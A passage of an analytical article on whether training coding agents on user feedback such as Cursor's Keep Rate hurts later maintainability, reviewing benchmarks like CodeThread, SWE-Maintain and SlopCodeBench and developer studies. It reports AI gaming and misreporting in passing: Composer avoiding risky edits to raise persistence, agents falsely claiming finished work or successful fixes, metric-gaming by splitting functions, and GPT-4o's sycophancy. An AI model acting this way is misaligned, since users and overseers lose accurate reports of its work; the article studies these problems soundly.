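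A bigger limitation is that users react before some faults appear. Most interactions are short, and Cursor says Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Users' reactions can reveal faults they notice in that time, such as a crash or a button that does nothing. But the shop's Patch B, with the member discount written out in two places, would look fine for six months. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. The reward doesn't meet that condition for faults like the one in Patch B, because users haven't noticed them when the feedback is collected.

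Waiting longer for feedback would conflict with Cursor's method. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release more than 850 versions in the six months before the shop changes its discount, so the mismatch would be evidence about a model replaced long ago. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from other versions is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Training on quick feedback avoids that risk, but it favours whatever users can judge quickly.

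Cursor expects agents to work for longer in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", because the user would judge a complete result instead of a single edit. The delay before feedback would grow to hours, which is still far short of months. The agent's report on its work could also matter more to the reward, since a user who wasn't watching has to rely on it to know what happened.

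### What it means for an edit to persist

Whether an edit stays in the code is a better signal than whether the developer clicked "accept". If a developer accepts an edit and deletes it ten minutes later, the Keep Rate can reflect the deletion. It can also reflect fixes that a developer makes by hand without complaining, as long as they make them before the measurement.

An edit can also persist because nobody has read it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports, from Cursor's own data, that the share of its developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10 percent to around 40 percent in a month. Other edits persist because they are close enough to correct that fixing them isn't worth the trouble. A commenter on Hacker News argued that training on acceptance favours such suggestions. This is speculation, but a bias towards small defects is plausible, and those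 defects can accumulate in a codebase.

Measuring persistence may even penalize maintainable code. Developers often leave tangled code alone for fear of breaking something, but may readily rename, move or extend a clear function. If those changes count as lost edits, the clear function scores worse. How often this happens depends on how Cursor matches old code to new and how long it waits before checking, neither of which the company has published.

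The rate can also rise without any edit getting better. Suppose an agent makes 50 easy edits and 50 hard ones, and 90 percent of the easy edits and 50 percent of the hard ones persist. The overall rate is 70 percent. If the agent asks a question instead of making 10 of the hard edits, 65 of its 90 edits persist, or about 72 percent. That is a relative gain of 3.2 percent, larger than the change Cursor reported. Nothing indicates that the Composer 1.5 result arose this way. But because Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point, the persistence figure would be more informative if Cursor had also published the number of edits.

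The users who supply these signals may not be typical either. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the company may train on code, prompts and editor actions when a user turns Privacy Mode off. Cursor enables Privacy Mode by default for teams and doesn't train on their code while it is on. Long-lived company code, where maintenance matters most, is therefore probably under-represented in the training data.

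### The GPT-4o update, and features that retain users

OpenAI had already run into the problem of judging a model by the same kind of user feedback that it was trained on. For the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI had added users' thumbs ratings to the training rewards. It also lists thumbs ratings among the measures in its A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy.

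OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Two days of wide use had exposed what the A/B tests missed. This supports Cursor's argument, at least for faults like flattery that any reader can notice in the reply.

OpenAI kept using ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In its first account of the episode, it also said it was changing how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. For code, this would help when the user later has to change what the agent wrote, but it wouldn't capture the experience of a colleague who inherits the code.

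Companies also use reactions to decide which features to release. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview published by Willison (2026), Cat Wu explained how Anthropic does this for Claude Code. Staff and some early customers try a new feature first, and it has to reach a set number of active users and a set level of retention before general release. Although this process doesn't adjust the model's weights, it could still favour convenience over care, since people might stop using a feature that makes them pause to review code.

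Wu's team also turns complaints into evaluations of the agent's behaviour. Users dislike it when Claude Code says it has finished two of five parts and asks whether to continue. They object to the stopping, but the message accurately reports that work is unfinished. An evaluation that checked only whether the agent stopped to ask would pass an agent that did two parts and claimed to have finished all five, so the evaluation would also need to check the work.

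### No published result on maintainability

No company has published a measurement of how training on users' reactions affects the later maintainability of code. Cursor comes closest to having the necessary data, but its public figures cover activity and early outcomes. Its Insights page reports that AI edits per developer have nearly tripled since the first week of January 2026 and that the median pull request, a set of changes submitted for review, has more than doubled in size. It also reports that developers merge 67 percent of its cloud agents' pull requests after the shortest conversations and 59 percent after the longest. Merge rates are an early measure because developers decide whether to merge before anyone has had to build on the code.

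The newer models don't fill this gap. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents, followed by reinforcement learning on specially built problems. Learning from records of interactions differs from being rewarded for users' reactions, and the announcement reports benchmark scores, not later maintenance costs. To measure how the user-based reward affects maintenance, Cursor would have to give comparable teams versions trained with and without it, then record how much work the next changes to their code required. Its A/B tests already split users into groups, but the published comparison covers only persistence, complaints and speed.

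## Is code written by agents harder to build on?

Researchers outside the AI companies give an agent the same task twice, once on code that people wrote and once on code that an agent wrote, and compare how often it succeeds. They vary the starting code because they can't retrain a commercial agent with a different reward. Two such experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Patel and colleagues found that agents do worse on agent-written code even when it passes the existing tests, while Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage once the code passes. Agents did the later work in both experiments, so the results don't show how human maintainers would fare.

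### The same request on human code and on agent code

Patel and colleagues built CodeThread, a method for turning an ordinary benchmark problem into two steps. Each problem consists of a real bug report or feature request, the project's code from before the developers dealt with it, and tests for the solution. The researchers delete the bodies of some functions, a language model describes what those functions should do, and an agent fills them in again. An agent then handles the original request twice, once on the developers' code and once on the version with agent-written functions.

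Before the second step, the agent-written version has to pass all the tests that the developers' version passes. It also has to fail the tests for the next task, because otherwise the agent would already have done that task.

The researchers used 1,377 problems from four benchmarks, in ten programming languages. They ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 in the same harness. On the problems shared by all four models, the largest drop on agent code was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long changes to professional code. A few scores were higher on agent code, with GPT-5 gaining 3.1 points in one benchmark and 0.8 in another, and Claude gaining 6.2 points on FeatBench, which tests new features. The models shared only 16 FeatBench problems, so Claude's gain there amounts to one problem and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop to two.

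Adding up each model's results over all four benchmarks gives steadier figures:

| Model | Pairs | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 583 | 322 | 295 | −4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 519 | 249 | 244 | −1.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 704 | 374 | 312 | −8.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 754 | 417 | 380 | −4.9 |

The overall loss is about 5 points. GPT-5 lost very little and GLM 4.7 lost a lot, but the table is not a ranking because the models didn't all work on the same problems. The researchers ran each version once, so luck affects any single pair. But of the 454 pairs with different outcomes, 64 percent favoured the human code, and luck alone would have split them about evenly.

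The average drop on the shared problems also varied by type of work, from 4 points for bug fixes to 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

### Complexity doesn't explain the gap

Patel and colleagues tested whether the outcomes differed because agents write longer or more complex functions. They ran a regression on 405 of the pairs with different outcomes to see which features predicted whether the human or the agent version had led to success. For the inherited code, the two measures of complexity and two measures of length all had odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no relationship.

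A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function treats bad input or errors. For example, the developers' function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's fills in an empty value and continues, or the agent might add a check that rejects input the original accepted. When the agent's code had such a difference, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high (95 percent interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model labelled the cases, and a human audit confirmed its labels in 48 of 50 sampled cases.

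These differences fit the definition of code debt, because the code passes its current tests and causes trouble later. But they are also close to ordinary bugs, since the agent has changed the program's behaviour and no test has caught it. The shop's Patch B, by contrast, behaves exactly like Patch A and takes more work to maintain only because of how it is written.

Differences between the agent's functions and the developers' also account for only part of the gap. The researchers looked at 262 pairs in which only the human version led to success and the agent's functions had diverged from the developers'. A language model traced the failing test to that divergence in 54 pairs, or 21 percent, and judged the failure unrelated in 74 percent. In the regression, failure on agent code was also more likely when the agent added more lines for the follow-on request than it did on human code. The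 extra lines could be a symptom rather than a cause, since a struggling agent may write more code.

### When an agent inherits its own failures

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode has three successive changes from a project's history. An agent makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own, even when its own were wrong. Every task begins in a new session, so only the code carries over.

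They ran five systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95 percent interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap averaged 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better, so variation between repeated runs can't explain the later losses.

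When the tests for all earlier tasks also had to pass, agents succeeded in 33.6 percent of cases starting from the developers' code and 19.6 percent starting from their own, a loss of 14.0 percentage points.

Most of this loss came from inherited test failures. In 1,349 of the pairs, about two-thirds, the agent's code was already failing an earlier test when the new task began. In 28 percent of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step, so the later task started without that work. In 38 percent, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26 percent, the code lacked names or function signatures that the tests required. The rest were unclear.

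Agents rarely repaired these failures, and only 1.9 percent of the affected tasks ended with every test passing. The study's design partly explains this, since nobody asked the agents to fix old problems and they couldn't see the hidden tests. But the failures also interfered with new work, which the agents completed 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code. In the 647 pairs without inherited failures, the drop was 1.4 points, which could be chance. Given the sizes of the two groups, the pairs with inherited failures accounted for more than 90 percent of the overall drop in completed tasks.

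The researchers then removed 10 pairs in which the agent's earlier change had already solved the next task, and 18 that they couldn't check. In the remaining 619 pairs, agents solved the new task without breaking any earlier tests 57.0 percent of the time when starting from their own code and 54.3 percent when starting from the developers' code. The difference is +2.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to +6.1, so on this measure the agents' code is unlikely to be at a disadvantage of more than half a point.

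On the new task alone, the same pairs show a difference of −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest disadvantage is possible. The two figures differ because agents working from their own code solved slightly fewer new tasks but broke earlier behaviour less often when they solved one.

Code debt did turn up in individual cases. One task was to add Python 3 support to a Python 2 library for scheduling expressions. The library used some older names that Python 3 lacks. The developers defined those names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only in the function the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. The project later added code that used the old names elsewhere in the file. As a result, 8 of 10 tests for the third task failed on the agent's version, in code unrelated to the request.

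### Why the two experiments disagree

The agent code in CodeThread had to pass the existing tests, so known test failures can't explain its 5-point gap. A more likely reason is that CodeThread has the agent rewrite functions in the part of the program that the next request concerns, so the later work has to deal with them directly. In SWE-Maintain, by contrast, 55 of the 200 later tasks are functionally independent of the earlier ones, and only 122 change a file that an earlier developer patch also changed. The developers' patches are also small, with a median of 17 lines. An awkward small change in one file will often have no effect on work in another.

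The losses in CodeThread also came mostly from larger jobs. Two-thirds of the tasks that agents lost were from SWE-Bench Pro, where the average request involves changes to about five files. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists mostly of small bug fixes, the loss was about 3 points. Pan and colleagues leave open that the new task alone could account for a loss of that size.

Passing the existing tests also means something different in each experiment. CodeThread uses a project's existing tests for the old functions, which miss differences in error handling. For SWE-Maintain, reviewers checked that every hidden test matched a requirement in the task's instructions, and the researchers wrote new tests for 108 of the 300 tasks. These tests check the required behaviour more closely, though still incompletely. With better tests, some of the problems that Patel and colleagues observed with agent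 code would have shown up earlier as test failures. Whether a problem counts as code debt or as an inherited test failure therefore depends partly on how thorough the tests are.

The experiments had no model in common. In CodeThread, GPT-5 lost 1 point and GLM 4.7 lost almost 9, so the choice of models alone could explain much of the disagreement.

Selection may also have widened the difference between the results. CodeThread excludes cases where the agent's rewritten functions already pass the tests for the next request. When that request is a bug report, the developers' code contains the bug, so CodeThread excludes the cases where the agent happened to write the function correctly. The code that remains may be worse than what the agent usually writes. Patel and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias but say that most problems remain after the filter. However, their full results cover only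 704 of the 1,377 problems for GLM 4.7 and 754 for MiniMax M2.5.

SWE-Maintain's +2.7 figure may make agents' code look easier to build on than it is, because it covers only code from agents that had passed every earlier test. Agents did this more often in easier episodes. Comparing the same tasks from both starting points accounts for the difference in difficulty, but it still leaves out the code that failed earlier tests. If an agent's poorly structured first change causes it to fail the second task, the failure counts as an inherited test failure at the third task, even though code debt caused it. Some of the harm from bad structure may therefore be counted in the group with failing tests.

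CodeThread's gap was larger on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-Bench Verified, which suggests that models' familiarity with the developers' code isn't the main cause. Models have probably seen many popular open-source projects in training, which could make that code easier for them to extend. But SWE-Bench Verified draws on very well-known projects, so one would expect familiarity to produce a larger gap there.

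The experiments indicate that earlier failures nobody fixed make code much harder to build on. Agent code that passes its tests also makes later work harder, but this effect is smaller and less certain. It seems to depend on the model and on how directly the next task builds on the agent's code. A team that reruns the tests for all earlier work after each change would catch most of what went wrong in SWE-Maintain, but would miss changes in error handling that no test covers.

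### Longer sequences of changes

Real projects go through many more than three changes. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-STEPS, a set of 168 tasks built from 963 pull requests in six Python projects. Each task is a sequence of 3 to 11 pull requests, typically one to three weeks of a developer's work. In one setting, the agent receives the requests one at a time and keeps its code and its memory of the conversation. In another, it gets all the requirements at once. For comparison, it also handles each request separately on clean, human-checked code.

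Success rates were up to 20 points higher on the separate requests than in the other settings. That difference is larger than in either paired experiment, but inherited code is only one possible reason for it. The settings also differ in how much the agent has to keep track of, and on the separate requests the agent gets test feedback. Shastry and colleagues also report that, when measured with the code-analysis tool SonarQube, agents' solutions scored worse than the developers' on complexity and estimated debt.

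*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents over longer stretches of development. Each of its 100 tasks gives agents an old version of a Python project and asks them to pass the tests of a later version, which its developers reached after an average of 233 days and 71 commits. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code.

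The score for a run is an average over the rounds, with more weight on later ones:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱa(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ

Here a(cᵢ) is the share of the gap to the later version's tests that the agents have closed by round i. It is negative if fewer tests pass than at the start. Agents that have closed 20 percent of the gap by round 1 and 80 percent by round 2 score 0.5 with γ = 1 and 0.6 with γ = 2, because γ = 2 gives the second round twice the weight of the first.

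Among the 20 models tested, newer ones scored higher than older ones from the same company, and Claude Opus models scored highest. Most models at some point broke a previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in fewer than half. These rates may overstate the problem for ordinary use, because the agent that wrote the code was instructed not to run any tests.

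Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the developers' on tasks the agents completed. Code from 15 of the 20 models did better on a check of surface conventions such as naming and line length, but code from all 20 did worse on the maintainability index, a formula that combines complexity with other measures. A lower index is weak evidence that the next change would go worse, since neither the complexity nor the length of the inherited code predicted trouble in CodeThread. SWE-CI has no runs that start partway through from the developers' code, so it can't separate the effect of the agents' earlier changes from the difficulty of the later ones.

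### What happens to a program's structure

In all of these experiments, agents start from a project that people designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents write programs from scratch and then keep extending them. Its 36 problems have 196 checkpoints in total, and each checkpoint adds requirements. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The tool must first support plain text and pattern searches in Python files, then handle more languages, then support searches based on the structure of the code. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it at later checkpoints.

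The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the concentration of a program's complexity in a few overgrown functions. It combines a function's cyclomatic complexity (CC), its decision points plus one, with its number of source lines (SLOC). Each function f gets a "mass":

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that lies in functions with a CC above 10:

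erosion = mass of functions with CC > 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a small search tool has three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find matches | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| Read files | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Print results | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only the first function is above the threshold, so erosion is 72/100 = 0.72. If the agent implements the next feature by adding two decisions and 13 lines to that function, the function's mass becomes 14 × 7 = 98 and erosion rises to 98/126 = 0.78. If the agent instead puts the feature in a new function with a CC of 3 and 16 lines, erosion falls to 72/112 = 0.64.

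An agent could game this measure in the way Cursor's researchers described for complexity metrics. Splitting the large function into two functions, one with five decisions and the other with six, would reduce erosion to zero.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

A line that both matches a pattern and duplicates another line counts once. If 50 lines of a 200-line program match a pattern, 40 are duplicates, and 20 of these do both, verbosity is (50 + 40 − 20)/200 = 0.35.

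The researchers tested 15 models, including Opus 4.5 to 4.7, GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6. No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8 percent of checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77 percent of the runs and verbosity during 75.5 percent. On one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines and a CC of 13 to 240 lines and a CC of 92 by the eighth and last checkpoint. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

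Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* gives a larger example resembling Patch B, from an earlier version of the benchmark. Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function to read numbers in a circuit simulator. When the next checkpoint required the program to handle unknown values too, the agent wrote a 75-line near-copy of the function instead of extending it. Both functions stayed unchanged through the last four checkpoints, while the agent added more than 4,500 lines of other code.

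Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, which averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents. Erosion rose in 53 percent of the human projects, but about five times more slowly per step than in the agents' code. The comparison is rough because the agents were building new programs under a two-hour limit per run, while many of the human projects had matured over years. A high score also isn't always a sign of neglect. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate file for each type of model.

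The benchmark's own data suggest that erosion hardly makes the next step harder for an agent. Erosion had a correlation of −0.018 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint, which is practically zero, and 0.167 with the cost of that checkpoint. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. This agrees with the regression in CodeThread. At the scale of these programs, agents can apparently work in code that a person would find unpleasant to read, so erosion is better evidence about the style of agents' code than about how often their next change will fail.

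### Asking for better code

In the main runs, Orlanski and colleagues told the agent to solve the task completely and said this was all it needed to do. They also tried two prompts that asked for quality. The "anti-slop" prompt warned against oversized functions, needless checks, heavy nesting and similar habits. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. The table shows the results for the anti-slop prompt.

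| Model | Erosion, plain → anti-slop | Verbosity, plain → anti-slop | Checkpoints fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

With this prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had lower erosion than the average human project. The plan-first prompt had a smaller effect on both measures. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12 percent on average, and fewer checkpoints passed overall. GPT 5.5 passed 11 fewer of the 196 checkpoints. Later checkpoints also require the earlier tests to pass, so a single early mistake can make several checkpoints fail.

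The prompts made the code better from the start but mostly didn't stop it from getting worse with each extension. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt. Some of the gain may also be superficial, because the prompt names several of the habits that the verbosity score penalises, such as creating variables that are used only once.

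Still, the experiment shows that the models could write code with much lower erosion than they did by default, so lack of skill doesn't fully explain their usual style. Training on approval might have taught them that style, but so might training on tests, the code they learned from, or an instruction to do nothing beyond solving the task. None of the experiments can separate these causes, because they vary who wrote the inherited code, how many changes came before, or what the prompt asked for. Separating them would require comparing models trained with and without users' reactions, as Cursor could do. Follow-on tasks like those in CodeThread could measure how easy each model's code is to build on, and some researchers propose using such tasks as a reward.

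### Newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes models released since the original study. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, fully passed 16.3 percent of checkpoints, only three checkpoints more than GPT 5.5. Opus 5.5 reached 14.3 percent and Fable 5.1 reached 13.3 percent. The more capable models are therefore little better at keeping every earlier requirement working while they extend a program.

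Opus 5.5's erosion score fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at the highest setting, where it cost about four times as much per checkpoint and passed slightly fewer checkpoints. GPT-6 Sol scored above 0.75 at both settings. Fable 5.1 had the lowest erosion of the newer models at 0.47, still above the 0.34 average for human projects. Snorkel AI doesn't list the prompt for each run, and some of the older entries match runs with the quality prompts, so small differences between models mean little. Neither CodeThread nor SWE-Maintain includes models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, so they don't show whether the newest agents still perform worse when building on their own code.

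## Do developers see the later costs when they accept an agent's work?

The benchmark experiments exposed problems in agents' code by setting the next task on top of it. A developer deciding whether to accept a change has to predict those problems, usually after a short look. If developers predict them well, their approval already reflects maintainability, and training on approval is less risky than the theory suggests.

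### How much agent code developers keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves each session and links it to the resulting commit, a set of changes recorded in the project's history. The researchers could therefore compare the lines an agent wrote with the lines the developer committed.

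Of the lines agents wrote, 59.4 percent reached a commit. Agents overwrote some of their own lines first, and developers kept 65.4 percent of the rest. Developers deleted about 30 percent of everything the agents wrote, which accounts for most of the loss. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

Developers clearly filter agents' output, but they may not filter out the right lines:

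| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent lines that reached a commit | New security warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 25.0% | – | 0.12 |
| Developer and agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent (over 99%) | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Baumann and colleagues use "vibe coding" to describe sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. Developers kept more of the agent's lines in these sessions, but the commits introduced about three times as many security warnings per line as code that developers and agents wrote together. A reward based on how much code persists, like Cursor's Keep Rate, would favour the vibe-coded sessions. The researchers can't tell whether developers kept more because the code suited them better or because they looked less closely.

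The warnings come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, and a third of them come from one rule about how projects refer to outside build scripts. Developers may also vibe-code different kinds of software. The comparison therefore shows that a high acceptance rate can accompany the warnings, but not that less scrutiny caused them.

In the first release of the data, from April 2026, only 44.3 percent of agents' lines reached a commit. By September, the number of repositories in the data had more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions had fallen from 85 to 69 percent. Agents may have improved, but the change in who was using which agent could also explain much of the rise in the share of lines committed.

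### What silence says about a change

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back in 45.7 percent. Pushback means that the user's next message corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that something is broken. Users also push back when they change their minds, so pushback doesn't always indicate a fault. The 45.7 percent is a rough figure because a small language model sorted the messages, and in a test on 100 of them it agreed with people 79 times on whether a message was pushback at all.

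Users who object this often are paying attention, but in the examples Baumann and colleagues give, they are objecting to problems visible during the session. One agent overlooked an available data field. Another announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still failing.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat*, a version of the data prepared for evaluating agents, turns these reactions into an approval score. The agent's answer counts as accepted if the user doesn't push back in their next message, even if they haven't looked at the code yet. The last code delivered in a session is often the version the user keeps, but there is no next message from which to judge their reaction.

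The data exclude sessions in which the user threw everything away, because Entire saves a log only with a commit. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 65.9.

A user's silence about a change can be weak evidence that it will be easy to maintain. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes will be hard to maintain, and users object to 50 percent of those and 45 percent of the others. Then 10 hard-to-maintain changes and 44 others pass without complaint, so 18.5 percent of the changes that pass (10/54) are hard to maintain, barely below the original 20 percent. Silence would be useful evidence only if users objected much more often to hard-to-maintain changes at delivery. SWE-chat doesn't follow the code after the commit,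 so it can't show whether they do.

### Developers misjudged their own speed

Developers can also misjudge how much time they have just lost. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

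The developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and the developers would believe it had taken 48.

The developers could tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. But they misjudged the effect of AI across the whole set, which shows that developers can believe a tool is saving them time when it isn't. Users might still rank two agents' patches correctly, because an error that applied equally to both agents would cancel out in the comparison.

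The slowdown did not reappear in a larger trial that METR (2026) started in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 newcomers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

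More recent self-reports are still hard to trust. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. These were the most extreme answers, so they don't show how far off the typical respondent was.

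### What maintainers turn away

A project's maintainers may notice problems that tests miss. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 agent patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they reviewed it much as they normally would, except that they ignored missing tests.

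The reviewers also judged 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent. METR divided each agent's merge rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models.

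Careful reviewers can therefore see some of the qualities that affect maintenance. But their verdicts are predictions, since METR didn't test whether the patches they rejected would have been harder to maintain. The low acceptance rate for human patches also shows how much their verdicts vary. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the results don't give a rejection rate for current agents.

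Much everyday review is lighter than this, and a merged pull request doesn't guarantee that a second person read the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests produced by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no visible AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from a few people who submit many changes.

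### Later costs in real projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looks for later costs in 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It matches these with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't adopted it. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the matched projects from the change in the adopting projects over the same months. This removes trends that affect both groups, provided the groups would otherwise have changed alike.

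In the first month, adopting projects added roughly three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Code complexity rose by 42 percent on average and static-analysis warnings (possible faults found without running the code) rose by 30 percent, and both increases lasted. The share of duplicated lines showed no clear change.

Much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. In a second model, which accounts for the growth of the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9 percent. This model also links complexity to slower work later. Its coefficient of −0.718 on a logarithmic scale implies that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by about 39 percent, since 2 to the power of −0.718 is 0.61. (The paper's text gives a reduction of 64.5 percent, which doesn't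 follow from that coefficient.)

That could be a cost developers failed to foresee when they accepted the code. But complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel Cursor's boost, so rising complexity can't explain why the gain vanished within two months. He et al. suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Lines added are also a poor measure of useful work.

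The study's main weakness is that it treats a Cursor settings file in a repository as evidence of adoption, which shows that someone tried the tool but not how much they used it. In repositories where the people who edited that file also made at least 80 percent of the commits, warnings and complexity increased more, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the increases.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it was for other people to extend the code. Of the 151 participants, 95 percent were professional developers. About half added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Each of the remaining participants then extended a randomly assigned finished version without AI. The researchers measured how long this took, how productive these participants felt and how much of the code their tests covered. They also used CodeHealth,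 a score that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to understand.

The developers who inherited AI-assisted code were not significantly slower, and their finished code did not differ significantly in quality. This is good evidence against a large maintenance penalty for code that people write with an assistant. It is weaker evidence about coding agents, because the experiment took place in late 2024 and largely predates them. The original developers had an assistant's help but still wrote the feature themselves, whereas someone who vibe-codes may commit code they have barely read. The experiment also covered only one application and one follow-on task, and a smaller penalty could have gone undetected.

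*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted (undid) didn't rise.

Pull requests received less human review over the same period. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the number with none rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

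A steady reversion rate under these conditions is evidence in favour of the code, or of the automated reviews, whose coverage rose from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests. But with three times as many changes, the same rate still means about three times as many reversions. The rate also counts only changes that somebody chose to undo. When the shop's discount changes, a developer will edit Patch B rather than revert it, so this measure would miss its cost. The evidence also comes from a single company that was changing its review process at the same time, so the effects of AI-written code and the new process are hard to separate.

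### Why only some studies find a cost

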